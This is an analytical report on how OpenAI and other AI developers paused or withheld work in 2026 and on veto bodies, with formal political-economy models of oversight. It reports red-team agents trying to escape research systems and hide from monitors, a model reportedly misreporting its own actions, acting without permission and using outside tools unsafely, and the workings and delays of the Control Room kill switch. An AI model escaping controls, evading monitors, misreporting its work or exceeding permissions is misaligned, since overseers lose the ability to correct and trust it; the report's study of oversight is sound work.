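Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in some cases. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access during training. It did not find a way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI ran the test, set the standard and judged the result.

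According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to the Wall Street Journal's report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, her reasons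 were that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

The reports differ on how final the decision was. NPR called it a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. OpenAI gave up this version but hoped to train the same base model further and use it in later ones. In November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

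This is the best public example of safety staff influencing a launch. They found problems, and the company didn't release the model. Jain explained the decision but didn't claim to have imposed it. Altman described it on television as a normal business decision, made because the model would not have been good for users. If he didn't want to release the model after seeing the results, nobody needed to overrule him.

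### Anthropic and Meta

Other developers held work back in the same months. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In February, it had dropped its pledge to stop training, arguing, as Axios reported, that one developer pausing while others pressed on without strong safeguards could make the world less safe, but it evidently still thought some pauses worthwhile.

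Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. It is unclear whether a safety body forced the delay.

### Who made each decision?

| What stopped | How long | Evidence | Who is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models, before May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | The SSC asked for the delays |
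| Internal access to OpenAI's long-running model, by July | Undisclosed; limited access later resumed | Failures that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI, with no body named |
| Some of OpenAI's frontier training, summer | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, with no body named |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | The break-in; concerns about Astra's cyber capability | OpenAI, with no body named |
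| Some internal work on Astra, and its release | The release slipped by some weeks, to 3 September | Tests of its cyber capability | OpenAI, with no body named |
| OpenAI's frontier training and internal inference | 20 September to 1 October | A research model's internet access | OpenAI, with no body named |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in November | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions in tests | OpenAI; its head of safety systems gave the reasons |
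| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unclear | Anthropic; body unclear |
| Meta's Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Meta; body unclear |

A veto is imposed on leaders only when they want to go ahead and someone else stops them. The SSC's formal requests are the only entries that come close to this, and Kolter described no dispute over them. The other OpenAI decisions look like management's own choices, though the SAG or the SSC could have pressed for any of them in private.

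The August slowdown was different because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it. A written rule can restrain leaders even if no committee enforces it, since ignoring it would mean breaking a public promise. Still, OpenAI's own staff ran the tests that triggered the rule, and Altman had the final say on the safeguards.

OpenAI's leaders also had reasons to stop that had little to do with internal oversight. Hugging Face had reported the July attack to law enforcement. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Altman had already joined calls for the industry to slow down. A chief executive in that position might hold back a badly behaved model even without a safety committee. The 2026 pauses show that OpenAI can stop expensive work, but they are weak evidence that its veto bodies made it do so.

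### How OpenAI made sign-off on training enforceable

In November 2026, two months after calling for safety documentation on training runs, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from the model it is using. OpenAI can now enforce a refusal without relying on each research team to follow an order.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room works. Suppose a researcher wants to run an experiment in which a model learns to repair software. Her code first registers the job with Control Room and receives an identification number. Whenever the experiment needs output from the model, the code sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job.

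Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, which amounts to a sign-off on the job. Control Room lets OpenAI enforce this technically, presumably by withholding the model's output from any job without an approved case.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because its research code is spread across many teams and changes often. A stop button inside each team's code could easily break or go missing. If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject all requests until it recovers. The Insider reported that this protection already covered frontier research in November and would cover other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

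The model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds of the order to stop. The system takes this long because it briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds are counted only from when the order reaches Control Room.

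Finding the problem and deciding to act may take much longer than the 35 seconds Control Room needs to stop a job. If OpenAI still follows its August rule, it could take 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to decide whether the alert is false, so stopping the job would take about an hour in total. The monitoring models can be faster because they can order a stop themselves. A 35-second switch would have been little use in July without better monitoring, because OpenAI took a week to learn what its agents had done.

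The requirement applies to jobs in which a model acts as an agent, so it may not cover the earlier stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Researchers and monitoring systems can both stop a job, but it is unclear who can restart one. If the research team can do so on its own, a stop only delays the job briefly.

### Who approves the safety case?

In its accounts of Control Room, OpenAI refers to an "approved" safety case without identifying who approves it. The best indication comes from the guidelines it published on 28 September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Its examples were the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

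On paper, this veto is much stronger than the SAG's power to advise. If the head of safety refuses, the run stops even if the other two want it to go ahead. The veto also applies before training, where OpenAI's published rules had been weakest.

However, the three reviewers would all be managers at OpenAI. The head of research may well have proposed the run under review, since research leaders are responsible for these runs. The head of safety is more likely to object but works for Altman, the company's chief executive. The report doesn't describe what happens if Altman disagrees with a veto. If he can replace the reviewer or approve the run himself, a veto would stop a run only if he accepted it.

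The guidelines would also hold research leaders responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to write a careful case and fix problems early, but it could also tempt them to play down incidents, so the effect depends on whether someone else keeps the records. High-priority alerts would be harder to play down, because a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged one within a set time.

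OpenAI has not said that this exact panel approves the cases that Control Room requires. When the guidelines came out, OpenAI was already putting some of them into practice and expected to revise them. Its November account of model reviews is too loosely worded to show what role the SSC plays. The committee could have a large role, or it could see a summary after the managers have approved the run.

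The amount of work one safety case can cover also matters. Reviewers can judge the particular model and its safeguards if every large run needs its own case. If one case covers hundreds of similar jobs, they may approve it once and leave researchers to decide which later jobs fit. This would be faster, but a risky experiment could go ahead without a new review.

### Why a low number of vetoes proves little

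In September 2024, the SSC gained the power to delay releases, and by May 2026 it had formally requested two delays. The committee may have been ineffective, or so effective that it rarely had to object, and the number of requests alone doesn't show which.

Three hypothetical companies each plan 20 launches, and six of each company's plans are weak. At the first, leaders expect the committee to be strict, so they drop the six weak plans and submit the other 14, which the committee approves. At the second, leaders submit all 20 and the committee approves them unchanged. At the third, leaders submit all 20, and the committee asks for changes to the six weak plans before voting, then approves all 20. None of the three committees has recorded a veto, but only the first and third have made their companies safer.

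A fourth possibility is that the dangerous decision never reaches the committee. In July, staff chose to keep running the cybersecurity tests during an incident. That was an internal decision, so a record of release reviews would probably not include it.

There is some evidence for the first explanation, that leaders drop weak plans early. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra without any recorded refusal from the SSC. But it did so after two serious incidents and under heavy public pressure, so the committee may have had little to do with the decision. The next section considers whether the prospect of a veto, including a secret one, makes leaders more careful.

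Other evidence suggests that too much was getting through. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its launches, left the company and called its culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI was moving from launch to launch without the care he thought necessary, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's Attorney General also sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Robinson may be wrong about the company as a whole, and no court has yet tested the lawsuit's allegations. Both are still evidence against the idea that the SSC rarely objected because OpenAI's leaders were already so careful.

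Better records could distinguish between these explanations. The most useful record would be a list of every planned run, internal deployment and release, including those that leaders withdrew before review, with the date and reason for each withdrawal. This list would show six abandoned plans at the first invented company and none at the second.

The company could also keep each safety case as staff first submitted it, the reviewers' questions, and the version they approved. If reviewers often obtained an extra test or a stronger safeguard, they had an effect even if they never refused anything. If the first and final versions were nearly always the same, the cases were either very good or poorly reviewed. Comparing the approvals with later incidents would help show which. The company could occasionally give reviewers a deliberately flawed case to see whether they catch it.

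CIOL reports that OpenAI has released no figures on how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or on how many false alerts led to a stop. OpenAI could publish both figures, along with the number of safety cases reviewers rejected. Control Room already records when someone stops a job, which should make some of this easier.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the SSC had required changes or delayed a release, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, and what staff and access it has. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it had none, the second explanation would be more plausible, because four part-time directors without staff would struggle to find a flaw that OpenAI's managers had missed or left out. The restructuring agreements say OpenAI must publish an annual report on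 its mission, and the group wants these details in the first one. Some details could stay confidential for security reasons, but OpenAI could publish the number of reviews, changes and delays without revealing how any model works.

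## Does the prospect of a veto make leaders more careful?

The prospect of a veto can make leaders more careful or less, depending on what they lose if a plan is refused. Leaders who lose time, money or standing when a committee blocks a plan have a reason to prepare a safer one, while those who lose nothing can submit a weak plan and let the committee catch the mistakes. The formal models of this problem describe presidents, legislatures and courts, so applying their results to AI companies is an inference.

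### Two opposite predictions

Suppose Altman wants to launch a model, and his staff could first run an extra safety test that takes two weeks. If the SSC refused the launch, OpenAI would lose eight weeks. With these invented numbers, the test saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a refusal by more than 25 percentage points. A committee that refuses badly tested models therefore gives Altman a reason to test, and if he does, the committee may never have to refuse a launch.

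But the committee could also make Altman less careful. If he has doubts about a model, he might submit it anyway because he expects the reviewers to stop it if it is dangerous. His staff might test less because they expect someone else to check. If the reviewers assume that the staff tested thoroughly, the model may get less scrutiny than it would have without a committee.

Legal scholars have long had the same worry about courts, that legislators will think less about constitutional limits if they can rely on judges to enforce them. Fox and Stephenson trace this worry to James Bradley Thayer in 1893.

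### How a court can rescue or expose a leader

Fox and Stephenson model both possibilities with three players: a leader, a judge and a voter. The leader chooses between an ordinary policy and a bold one, such as an intrusive surveillance programme during a security scare. The bold policy is usually a mistake. A competent leader knows whether this case is an exception, while an incompetent one knows only the odds. The voter can't tell which kind of leader is in office.

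Competent and incompetent leaders both want the right policy and re-election, but wanting re-election tempts incompetent leaders to gamble. Suppose the ordinary policy is right 80% of the time and half of all leaders are competent. If incompetent leaders always chose the ordinary policy, choosing the bold one would prove a leader's competence, while the voter would see only a 44% chance that a leader who chose the ordinary policy was competent. An incompetent leader therefore sometimes picks the bold policy just to look capable, which Fox and Stephenson call posturing. In one of their examples, an incompetent leader who cares four times as much about re-election as about policy does this about 12% of the time.

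Now add the judge. She wants the right policy, ignores the election, and can block the bold option. She has some evidence of her own, though it is too weak to justify the bold policy by itself. The voter sees her ruling before the election. This changes the incompetent leader's position in two ways:

- **Rescue.** The judge may block his bad idea, so he can look bold with less risk of causing damage. This makes posturing more attractive.
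- **Exposure.** The judge overrules incompetent leaders more often than competent ones, so a block damages his reputation. This usually makes posturing less attractive.

The balance depends partly on how the judge behaves. Nothing changes if she approves everything. If she blocks everything, the voter learns nothing from her rulings and the bold policy never takes effect. The incompetent leader can then posture without doing harm, and he proposes the bold policy 20% of the time, as often as a competent leader does. Exposure works only if the judge can to some extent tell good proposals from bad ones and the voter hears the ruling before the election. If the ruling came later, the judge would still rescue the leader, but he would no longer face the electoral penalty, and he would posture more.

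A more accurate judge can even make the right policy slightly less likely. In another of Fox and Stephenson's calculations, a judge whose evidence is barely better than a coin toss ignores it and defers to the leader. When its accuracy rises to about 70%, she starts to act on it. Because she may now block a bad policy, the leader risks less by posturing. Posturing rises from about 12% to 15%, and the chance of the right policy falls from 86.4% to 86.3%.

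However, a veto can make leaders more careless and still lead to better results. If only a fifth of leaders are competent and the judge is fairly weak, she blocks every bold proposal. In one such case, posturing rises from 14.5% to 20%, but the chance of the right policy also rises, from 77% to 80%, because no reckless proposal takes effect.

The leader's motives matter too. Having a mistake vetoed is worth most to a leader who cares about the damage it would do. A leader who cares only about his career gains little from the veto, but exposure of the mistake threatens his job. Fox and Stephenson find that review can improve policy when leaders are ambitious enough and their average quality is neither too high nor too low. If leaders care enough about policy, the incompetent ones already hold back, so review cannot improve their decisions and may make them worse.

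Fox and Stephenson suggest that their analysis may extend to other kinds of oversight where a decision-maker with career concerns faces a reviewer who has none but may know less. A safety committee of outside directors roughly fits the description of that reviewer. Posturing at an AI company might mean rushing out a powerful model to convince investors that the company leads the field. If the parallel holds, a chief executive who sincerely worries about safety could be the one who relaxes most once a committee is in place.

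### Secret and public vetoes

This example and its numbers are invented for this report. A leader is considering a bold release that he suspects is flawed. He gains 2 by proposing it, because investors and staff admire ambition. If it goes out, the public has a 0.3 probability of discovering the flaw, in which case he loses 10. His expected loss of 3 exceeds the gain of 2, so he holds back.

Now the company sets up a committee that catches half of bad releases and keeps its decisions secret. The leader's expected loss falls to 1.5, so he goes ahead. If the company instead announces each block, and he loses 4 in reputation when blocked, his expected loss is half of 3 plus half of 4, or 3.5, so he holds back again.

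| Arrangement | Leader's expected cost | What he does | Bad releases that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 3 | Holds back | None |
| Secret veto | 1.5 | Proposes | Half |
| Public veto | 3.5 | Holds back | None |

The secret veto has made this cautious leader's conduct worse and raised the share of bad releases that reach the public from none to half. A more reckless leader who earns 4 from a bold release would go ahead under all three arrangements, so either kind of veto halves the bad releases that get out. If a company is equally likely to have a cautious or a reckless leader, an average of half of bad releases get out with or without the secret veto. The public veto reduces that share to a quarter.

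The result also depends on when the leader receives his reward of 2. In the example he keeps it even if the committee blocks the release, which could happen if he had already announced the model and could explain the delay as a technical problem. If the reward comes only when customers get the model, a secret veto halves his gain to 1 while his loss is still 1.5, so he holds back. The rescue effect is therefore more worrying for plans that a chief executive has already promoted to investors than for a model that nobody outside the company knows about.

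Publicity also works better with accurate reviewers. Suppose the committee wrongly blocks one in ten good releases. The expected penalty on a good proposal is 0.4, so the leader still brings it forward. If the committee blocked half of the good ones too, the expected penalty would be 2, which would cancel his gain and leave him no reason to bring forward even a safe model.

"Public" here means visible to whoever can reward or replace the leader. Even a confidential refusal by the SSC therefore hurts Altman if the directors count it against him. A request for more data probably hurts him less, because it looks like routine diligence.

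A committee could also discourage weak proposals without embarrassing anyone. Fox and Stephenson report that a judge who could make the bold policy more burdensome, instead of only allowing or blocking it, could eliminate posturing. They warn that she might find it hard to set the right burden or stick to it. At an AI company, preparing a safety case could serve as this burden. In the example, any burden above 0.5 would make the cautious leader hold back even under a secret veto. A good release that earned him 2 would still be worthwhile if the burden were below 2.

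### Reviewing before or after the launch

A veto before release protects leaders most fully from their own mistakes, because the mistakes never reach anyone. *Judicial Review Timing and Legislative Posturing* (Ward and Gabel) models a policy that runs for two periods. A judge who reviews the policy in advance can prevent the damage in both periods, but one who reviews it between them is too late to prevent the first period's damage, and the leader has to live with it. Review in advance therefore leads to at least as much posturing as later review, and often more.

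Ward and Gabel conclude that voters do better with advance review when leaders care mainly about re-election, because some of those leaders posture whatever happens and a judge who rules later can't undo the harm. Later review works better when leaders care a lot about policy, because the prospect of real damage is enough to restrain them.

For an AI company, review after release would mean letting people use a model and withdrawing it if it proved dangerous. That might make Altman more careful, but it would be a poor safeguard against a model that helps someone build a weapon, since the harm can't be reversed. A limited release is a possible compromise. The company faces some of the consequences of its mistakes while few people have access, and reviewers can still refuse a wider release. This works only for dangers that a small release would reveal without causing a disaster.

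### When leaders may choose whether to ask

So far the leader has had to accept review. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, compared three arrangements:

- **Sole authority.** The president decides alone.
- **Mandatory checks.** The president can't act unless Congress agrees.
- **Optional checks.** The president may ask Congress for approval but can also act without it.

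In *Complementary Constraints*, Nzelibe and Stephenson (2010) worked through an example about going to war. Voters get 1 from a successful war, 0 from a failed one and 0.5 from peace, so they want a war only if it has a better than even chance of success. Only the president knows this chance. There is a 25% risk that a special interest has captured him, in which case any war is worth an extra 0.4 to him. Voters can influence him only by deciding whether to re-elect him.

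When the president decides alone, the voters' best plan is to re-elect him after a success, remove him after a failure, and re-elect him 60% of the time if he keeps the peace. The chance of re-election after peace restrains a captured president, who would otherwise go to war with a 10% chance of success and now waits for 35%. But it also makes an honest president too cautious. He waits for 55%, although the voters would want him to act at anything above 50%.

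Under mandatory checks, Congress faces a 25% risk of capture, independent of the president's. Both are captured only about 6% of the time, so Congress stops many of the bad wars. Voters can then ease the pressure on the president and re-elect him about 53% of the time if he keeps the peace. An honest president now acts at about 51.5%, much closer to what voters want.

This also explains why a veto need not reduce how often policy changes. If voters kept their old 60% rule after Congress gained its veto, the chance of war would fall from 50% to about 47%, because Congress would block some wars and nothing would replace them. When voters ease the pressure, honest presidents propose more wars that are worth fighting, and the chance returns to 50%. In the 2008 working version of the model, the chance is one half under all three arrangements. The exact match comes from the model's simplifications,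 but the two opposing effects don't depend on it.

The evidence from real legislatures is mixed. Nzelibe and Stephenson cite a review by the political scientist David Mayhew, who found that the US Congress passed about as much major legislation when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. They also cite a later study that found fewer landmark laws when control was divided.

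At an AI company, the equivalent would be a board that gave its chief executive more freedom because it trusted the safety committee. If a launch went wrong after honest review, the directors would blame the chief executive less, who would then have less reason to hold back good models. A veto could then lead the company to choose better models to launch without launching fewer of them. This is again an inference, and it fails if the board punishes every bad result as harshly as before.

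### Why optional checks come out best

When checks are optional, voters can treat a president who acts alone differently from one who asks Congress first. In the example, voters re-elect the president 50% of the time if he proposes nothing, and 90% of the time if he asks Congress, is refused and backs down.

Acting alone then risks his career for little gain. Success raises his chance of re-election from 90% to 100%, and failure cuts it to zero. If Congress agrees, success and failure each move his chances by 50 percentage points. An honest president therefore defies Congress only if the war has more than a 70% chance of success. A captured president does so if the chance is above 50%, which is the threshold voters want.

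Nzelibe and Stephenson predict that voters give leaders little credit for acting alone, even when it works, and offer the 1999 Kosovo war as a case that seems to fit. President Clinton ordered air strikes without formal approval from Congress, and the popular media largely judged them a success, but his approval ratings barely moved. They acknowledge that existing data can't distinguish their explanation from the more familiar one, that politicians involve Congress to spread the blame.

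In the model, optional checks serve voters better than mandatory ones, but only slightly in this example. Compared with being perfectly informed, voters lose 3.75 thousandths of a unit under sole authority, 1.15 under mandatory checks, and 1.13 under optional checks. Most of the improvement comes from having a second body at all. The gap between optional and mandatory checks grows if capture is more likely. With a 50% risk of capture, optional checks remove a quarter of the loss that remains under mandatory ones.

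A veto can also encourage insincere proposals. A president who doesn't want a war but knows that Congress would refuse one gains by proposing it, because a refusal raises his chance of re-election from 50% to 90%. Similarly, the chief executive of an AI company could submit models he never intended to release and take credit for obeying the committee. A long list of refusals might therefore be as hard to interpret as a short one.

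### What if nobody can punish a leader who skips review?

The ranking depends on voters noticing that the president acted alone and punishing him for it. The first row of the table below gives Nzelibe and Stephenson's results. The other rows use their numbers for two situations that their example leaves out. Each figure is the voters' loss in thousandths of a unit, so lower is better.

| What voters can do | Sole authority | Mandatory checks | Optional checks |
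|---|---|---|---|
| See whether the president skipped Congress, and punish him for it | 3.75 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| See the result, but not whether he skipped Congress | 3.75 | 1.15 | 3.75 |
| Neither reward nor punish anyone | 20 | 5 | 20 |

The ranking depends on voters being able to see and punish what their leaders do. If voters can't see that the president skipped Congress, they can't reward him for asking, so optional checks do no better than sole authority. If they can't punish anyone, a president captured by a special interest starts a war with a 10% chance of success whenever he may act alone. A mandatory check still works because Congress can stop him without the voters' help. It fails only when a special interest has captured both the president and Congress.

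Nzelibe and Stephenson similarly limit their results to cases where voters can see how the government reached its decision and will learn something about the outcome before the election. They write that the best institutions may be quite different where elections don't restrain leaders.

AI companies look more like the lower rows of the table, at least from the public's point of view. Users can't dismiss Altman, and they may never learn that he overruled his advisers. OpenAI's SAG is close to an optional check, since Altman can reject its advice or decide without it. The board is in a better position than users, because OpenAI promises to document the SAG's reasoning and the directors can replace the chief executive. The arrangement could work fairly well if the directors read those records and penalise him for ignoring good advice. Otherwise, outsiders are safer with a mandatory sign-off.

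A company might still want a way to bypass the committee in an emergency, for example to release a fix during an attack. Judging by the models, this is reasonable only if someone other than the chief executive records each use and promptly reports it to the board. Otherwise the chief executive can call any urgent launch an emergency without facing consequences.

### Each side must lose when the other misbehaves

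A mandatory veto can also fail if both sides gain from the same bad decision, because they can approve it together. Persson, Roland and Tabellini argued in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) that checks work by creating a conflict of interest between two bodies while requiring both to agree. For this to work, each side has to lose something when the other misbehaves.

In their model, as Stephenson and Nzelibe summarise it, a president and a legislature share a public budget, and each wants to divert as much as possible to itself. If each can take money independently, voters end up worse off than under a single ruler, because each tries to take the money before the other does. Economists call this a common-pool problem.

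The solution is to make the two bodies depend on each other by having one propose the total budget and the other decide how to spend it. The first body then has little to gain from inflating the total, because it won't control the money. *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), a companion paper by the same economists, adds that voters should align the weaker body's interests with their own.

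A safety committee whose members held large shareholdings would probably fail this test. If a launch raised the share price, they and Altman would both profit, while the public carried much of the risk. The committee would do better if its members lost their seats after approving a model on poor evidence, because careless testing by Altman's staff would then threaten them too. But a member who is held responsible only for accidents can protect himself by refusing everything. Altman therefore needs a way to show the board that the committee has blocked a safe model, and the board needs to count that against the reviewers. A reviewer who is the leader's rival is a separate problem, because he may gain if a good launch fails.

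The common-pool problem may also apply to risk inside a company. A team that runs a dangerous test gets the results, while everyone shares the harm if it goes wrong. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began with one set of tests but also halted other teams' training. By analogy with the budget model, the SSC could limit the total risk that OpenAI may take, and research leaders could divide it among projects. A team that wanted to run a risky test would then have to persuade colleagues whose own projects would be left with a smaller share. This would be difficult to put into practice because OpenAI has no unit comparable to money for adding up the risks of different experiments.

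## Does a veto body change who gets to lead?

Boards judge chief executives mostly by results, and a veto changes which results they see. If a committee blocks a dangerous model, nobody gets hurt, but the board never sees the failure that would have helped it judge the person who proposed the launch. The board can use the refusal as evidence instead, provided that the committee is good at its job and the board knows what the committee did.

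### When a veto hides a poor leader

Suppose half of all chief executives, including newcomers, are careful and the rest are careless. Careful ones propose only sound models, while half of the models careless ones propose are flawed. The board sees what happens to one proposal, then dismisses the chief executive if a newcomer seems more likely to be careful.

Without a committee, and if every flaw causes a visible failure, a failed launch proves that the chief executive is careless. A successful one is good news:

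P(careful, given a success) = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%

Now add a committee that blocks every flawed model and, by mistake, a quarter of the sound ones. A careful chief executive has a 25% chance of a block and a careless one has a 62.5% chance, so a block is bad news:

P(careful, given a block) = (0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.625) = 29%

If the committee blocked half of all models at random, this figure would be 50%, and the board would learn nothing from a refusal. The table shows the chance that a company has a careful chief executive after the board decides.

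| Committee | If every flaw becomes visible | If 30% of flaws become visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 54% |
| Blocks all flawed models and no sound ones | 63% | 63% |
| Blocks all flawed models and a quarter of sound ones | 59% | 59% |
| Blocks half of all models at random | 56% | 52% |
| Quietly repairs every flawed model before launch | 50% | 50% |

When failures are easy to see, even the best committee can only help the board choose a leader as well as it could by watching how launches turn out. When most flaws stay hidden, even a committee that makes mistakes improves the choice of leader. AI models are probably closer to the second case, since a model could help criminals for months before anyone traced the harm to it.

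In the last row, quiet repairs prevent all the harm, but every launch succeeds no matter who is in charge, so the board keeps every leader.

The calculation assumes that the board hears about every block and that chief executives propose the same models with or without a committee. The second assumption is doubtful because the prospect of a veto can change what leaders propose. A real board also sees many launches, so it would learn more than the table suggests.

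### How good staff can rescue bad leaders

Quiet repair has a counterpart in government. *The Unelected Hand?* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models a politician who proposes one of two policies and a civil servant who may be able to replace it with the other. Voters see the resulting policy but not who wanted it. One of the policies, such as a corporate tax cut, always suits a special interest, so voters re-elect the politician only if the other takes effect.

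An honest civil servant who tries to get the policy right can mislead voters in two ways. If a corrupt politician proposes a harmful tax cut, the civil servant may stop it, and voters then re-elect the politician. Sometimes the tax cut is the right policy, but an honest politician avoids it for fear of looking corrupt. If the civil servant pushes it through, voters vote the honest politician out.

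A quick release would be the option that looks suspicious at an AI company. We can infer from the theoretical model that safety staff who fix a reckless chief executive's launches make him look careful. A careful chief executive might also delay a safe AI model to show that investors don't control him. If the reviewers then persuaded the company to release it, the board might think he is reckless.

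Influential staff can also improve a leader's behaviour. If civil servants often get their way, holding office gives an honest politician less control over later policy, so he has less reason to propose the wrong policy just to stay in power. Lodato and colleagues find that moderate influence can be best for voters, because it stops this pandering without handing policy to civil servants who may be corrupt themselves. They contrast this with earlier research, which found that influential civil servants weaken accountability.

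Staff who change a politician's proposal mislead voters about whom to elect only if voters can't see the original. If voters could see it, staff would still change the policy, but not how voters judge the politician. If a company kept its review records, its directors could find the original proposal there.

### What a leader reveals by acting alone

A stalemate can also hide who is at fault. In *Energy Versus Safety*, Noble (2021) compares a president who needs the legislature's agreement with one who can also act alone, though doing so leaves him somewhat worse off. The president and the legislature may each share the voters' aims or oppose them. If they disagree and nothing passes, voters know that one of them is to blame but not which, so they replace both.

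A president who acts alone shows voters which policy he prefers. If he enacts the policy they want, they learn that he shares their preference and the legislature doesn't. If he enacts the one they dislike, they remove him, so a president who values his job will often hold back.

The benefit to voters of letting the president act alone is modest and easily reversed. Suppose the president and the legislature each have a 70% chance of sharing the voters' aims. Out of a maximum of 2 over two terms, Noble's formulas give voters an expected 1.30 if the president can act alone and 1.23 if he needs the legislature's agreement. If the legislature's chance rises to 80%, the figures are 1.30 and 1.38, so voters do better when the president needs its agreement.

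If this reasoning applies to OpenAI, which is again an inference, it would favor letting Altman overrule the SSC so that the board could judge him by the results. The argument would be weak if the model were dangerous. In one extension, Noble finds that requiring agreement becomes more attractive as the worst policy becomes more harmful. In another, the advantage of acting alone shrinks, and can disappear, as voters become more likely to see what each side wanted. OpenAI's directors can ask who proposed a launch and who objected, so they don't need to let a risky launch go ahead to find out.

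### Appointing the proposer and the reviewer together or apart

A board that can replace the chief executive and the safety reviewers separately can be worse off than one that must keep or replace them all together, even though it has more choice. *A Political Economy of the Separation of Electoral Origin* (Buisseret, 2013) shows how separate appointment can make a reviewer's refusal so unreliable that the extra choice isn't worth having.

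His model has a proposer and a reviewer, each of whom may be able or weak:

- An able proposer always brings forward good policies, while half of a weak one's policies are bad.
- An able reviewer can tell good policies from bad, while a weak one is only guessing.
- If the reviewer approves a policy, voters find out whether it was good. If she vetoes it, they never do.

The proposer and the reviewer both want to keep their jobs. If voters knew who was able, they would always prefer to appoint the two separately, since they could then keep an able reviewer and drop a weak proposer. But voters have to work out who is able from what happens, which gives a weak reviewer a reason to act like an able one.

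A weak reviewer who approves a bad policy reveals that she is weak. If she vetoes, she looks as if she has spotted a flaw, and voters can't check whether she has. When she is appointed separately from the proposer, she can keep her position even if her veto brings the proposer down, so she sometimes vetoes at random. In equilibrium, she does this exactly as often as an able reviewer vetoes for good reason, so voters learn nothing about her ability from the veto.

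Under joint appointment, voters must keep or replace the proposer and the reviewer together. A reviewer who vetoes a proposal to look good may therefore lose her job, because the veto also makes the proposer look bad. If able proposers are common enough, voters replace both after any veto, so a weak reviewer approves everything. Only an able reviewer then ever vetoes, so a veto proves that the proposer was weak.

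The table applies Buisseret's equations to 1,000 proposals, 250 of them bad, when half of proposers and half of reviewers are able.

| | Joint appointment | Separate appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Good policies blocked | 0 | 94 |
| Bad policies that take effect | 125 | 94 |
| Chance that a proposer is able, given a veto | 0% | 25% |
| Chance that the next proposer is able | 62.5% | 61% |

Buisseret concludes that voters are more likely to get an able proposer under separate appointment, even though they learn less. With these numbers, they are more likely to get one under joint appointment, because random vetoes make voters dismiss some able proposers. His conclusion holds when able proposers are scarce. If only a fifth are able, the next proposer is able 26% of the time under separate appointment and 25% under joint appointment.

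In the main example, separate appointment prevents 31 bad policies and blocks 94 good ones. Buisseret treats the harm from a bad policy as equal to the benefit from a good one, so joint appointment is better overall. But people at risk from a dangerous AI model might reasonably count a wrongful release as more than three times as bad as a wrongful block. Those people would then prefer the separately appointed reviewer, even with its random vetoes, if everyone behaved as before.

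Some evidence fits the model. Presidents, whom voters elect separately from the legislature, get less of their programme passed than prime ministers. The gap remains after researchers account for which parties hold a majority. Buisseret admits that many other theories would predict the same pattern.

OpenAI's arrangement seems to resemble one in which the leader and the veto body are appointed separately, because its directors could dismiss Altman and leave the Safety and Security Committee in place. A committee member who wanted to look vigilant could then refuse a launch on weak evidence, and the board would learn less about Altman from the refusal. This should matter less if members care little about being reappointed.

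OpenAI's board can also ask someone else to test a blocked AI model, since the AI model still exists. Voters in the theoretical model have no such option, because a vetoed policy never produces any results. Bluffing is riskier for reviewers who expect a second test.

### One leader for both capability and safety?

A company can also divide the work itself, by giving one person responsibility for building better models and another responsibility for making them safe. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Unified versus Divided Political Authority*, compare one politician who runs two tasks with two politicians who run one each. In their model, the result of each task is the sum of three things:

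result = effort + competence + luck

Voters see only the results, and the politicians don't know their own competence either. A politician who is good at one task tends to be good at the other, though the link may be weak.

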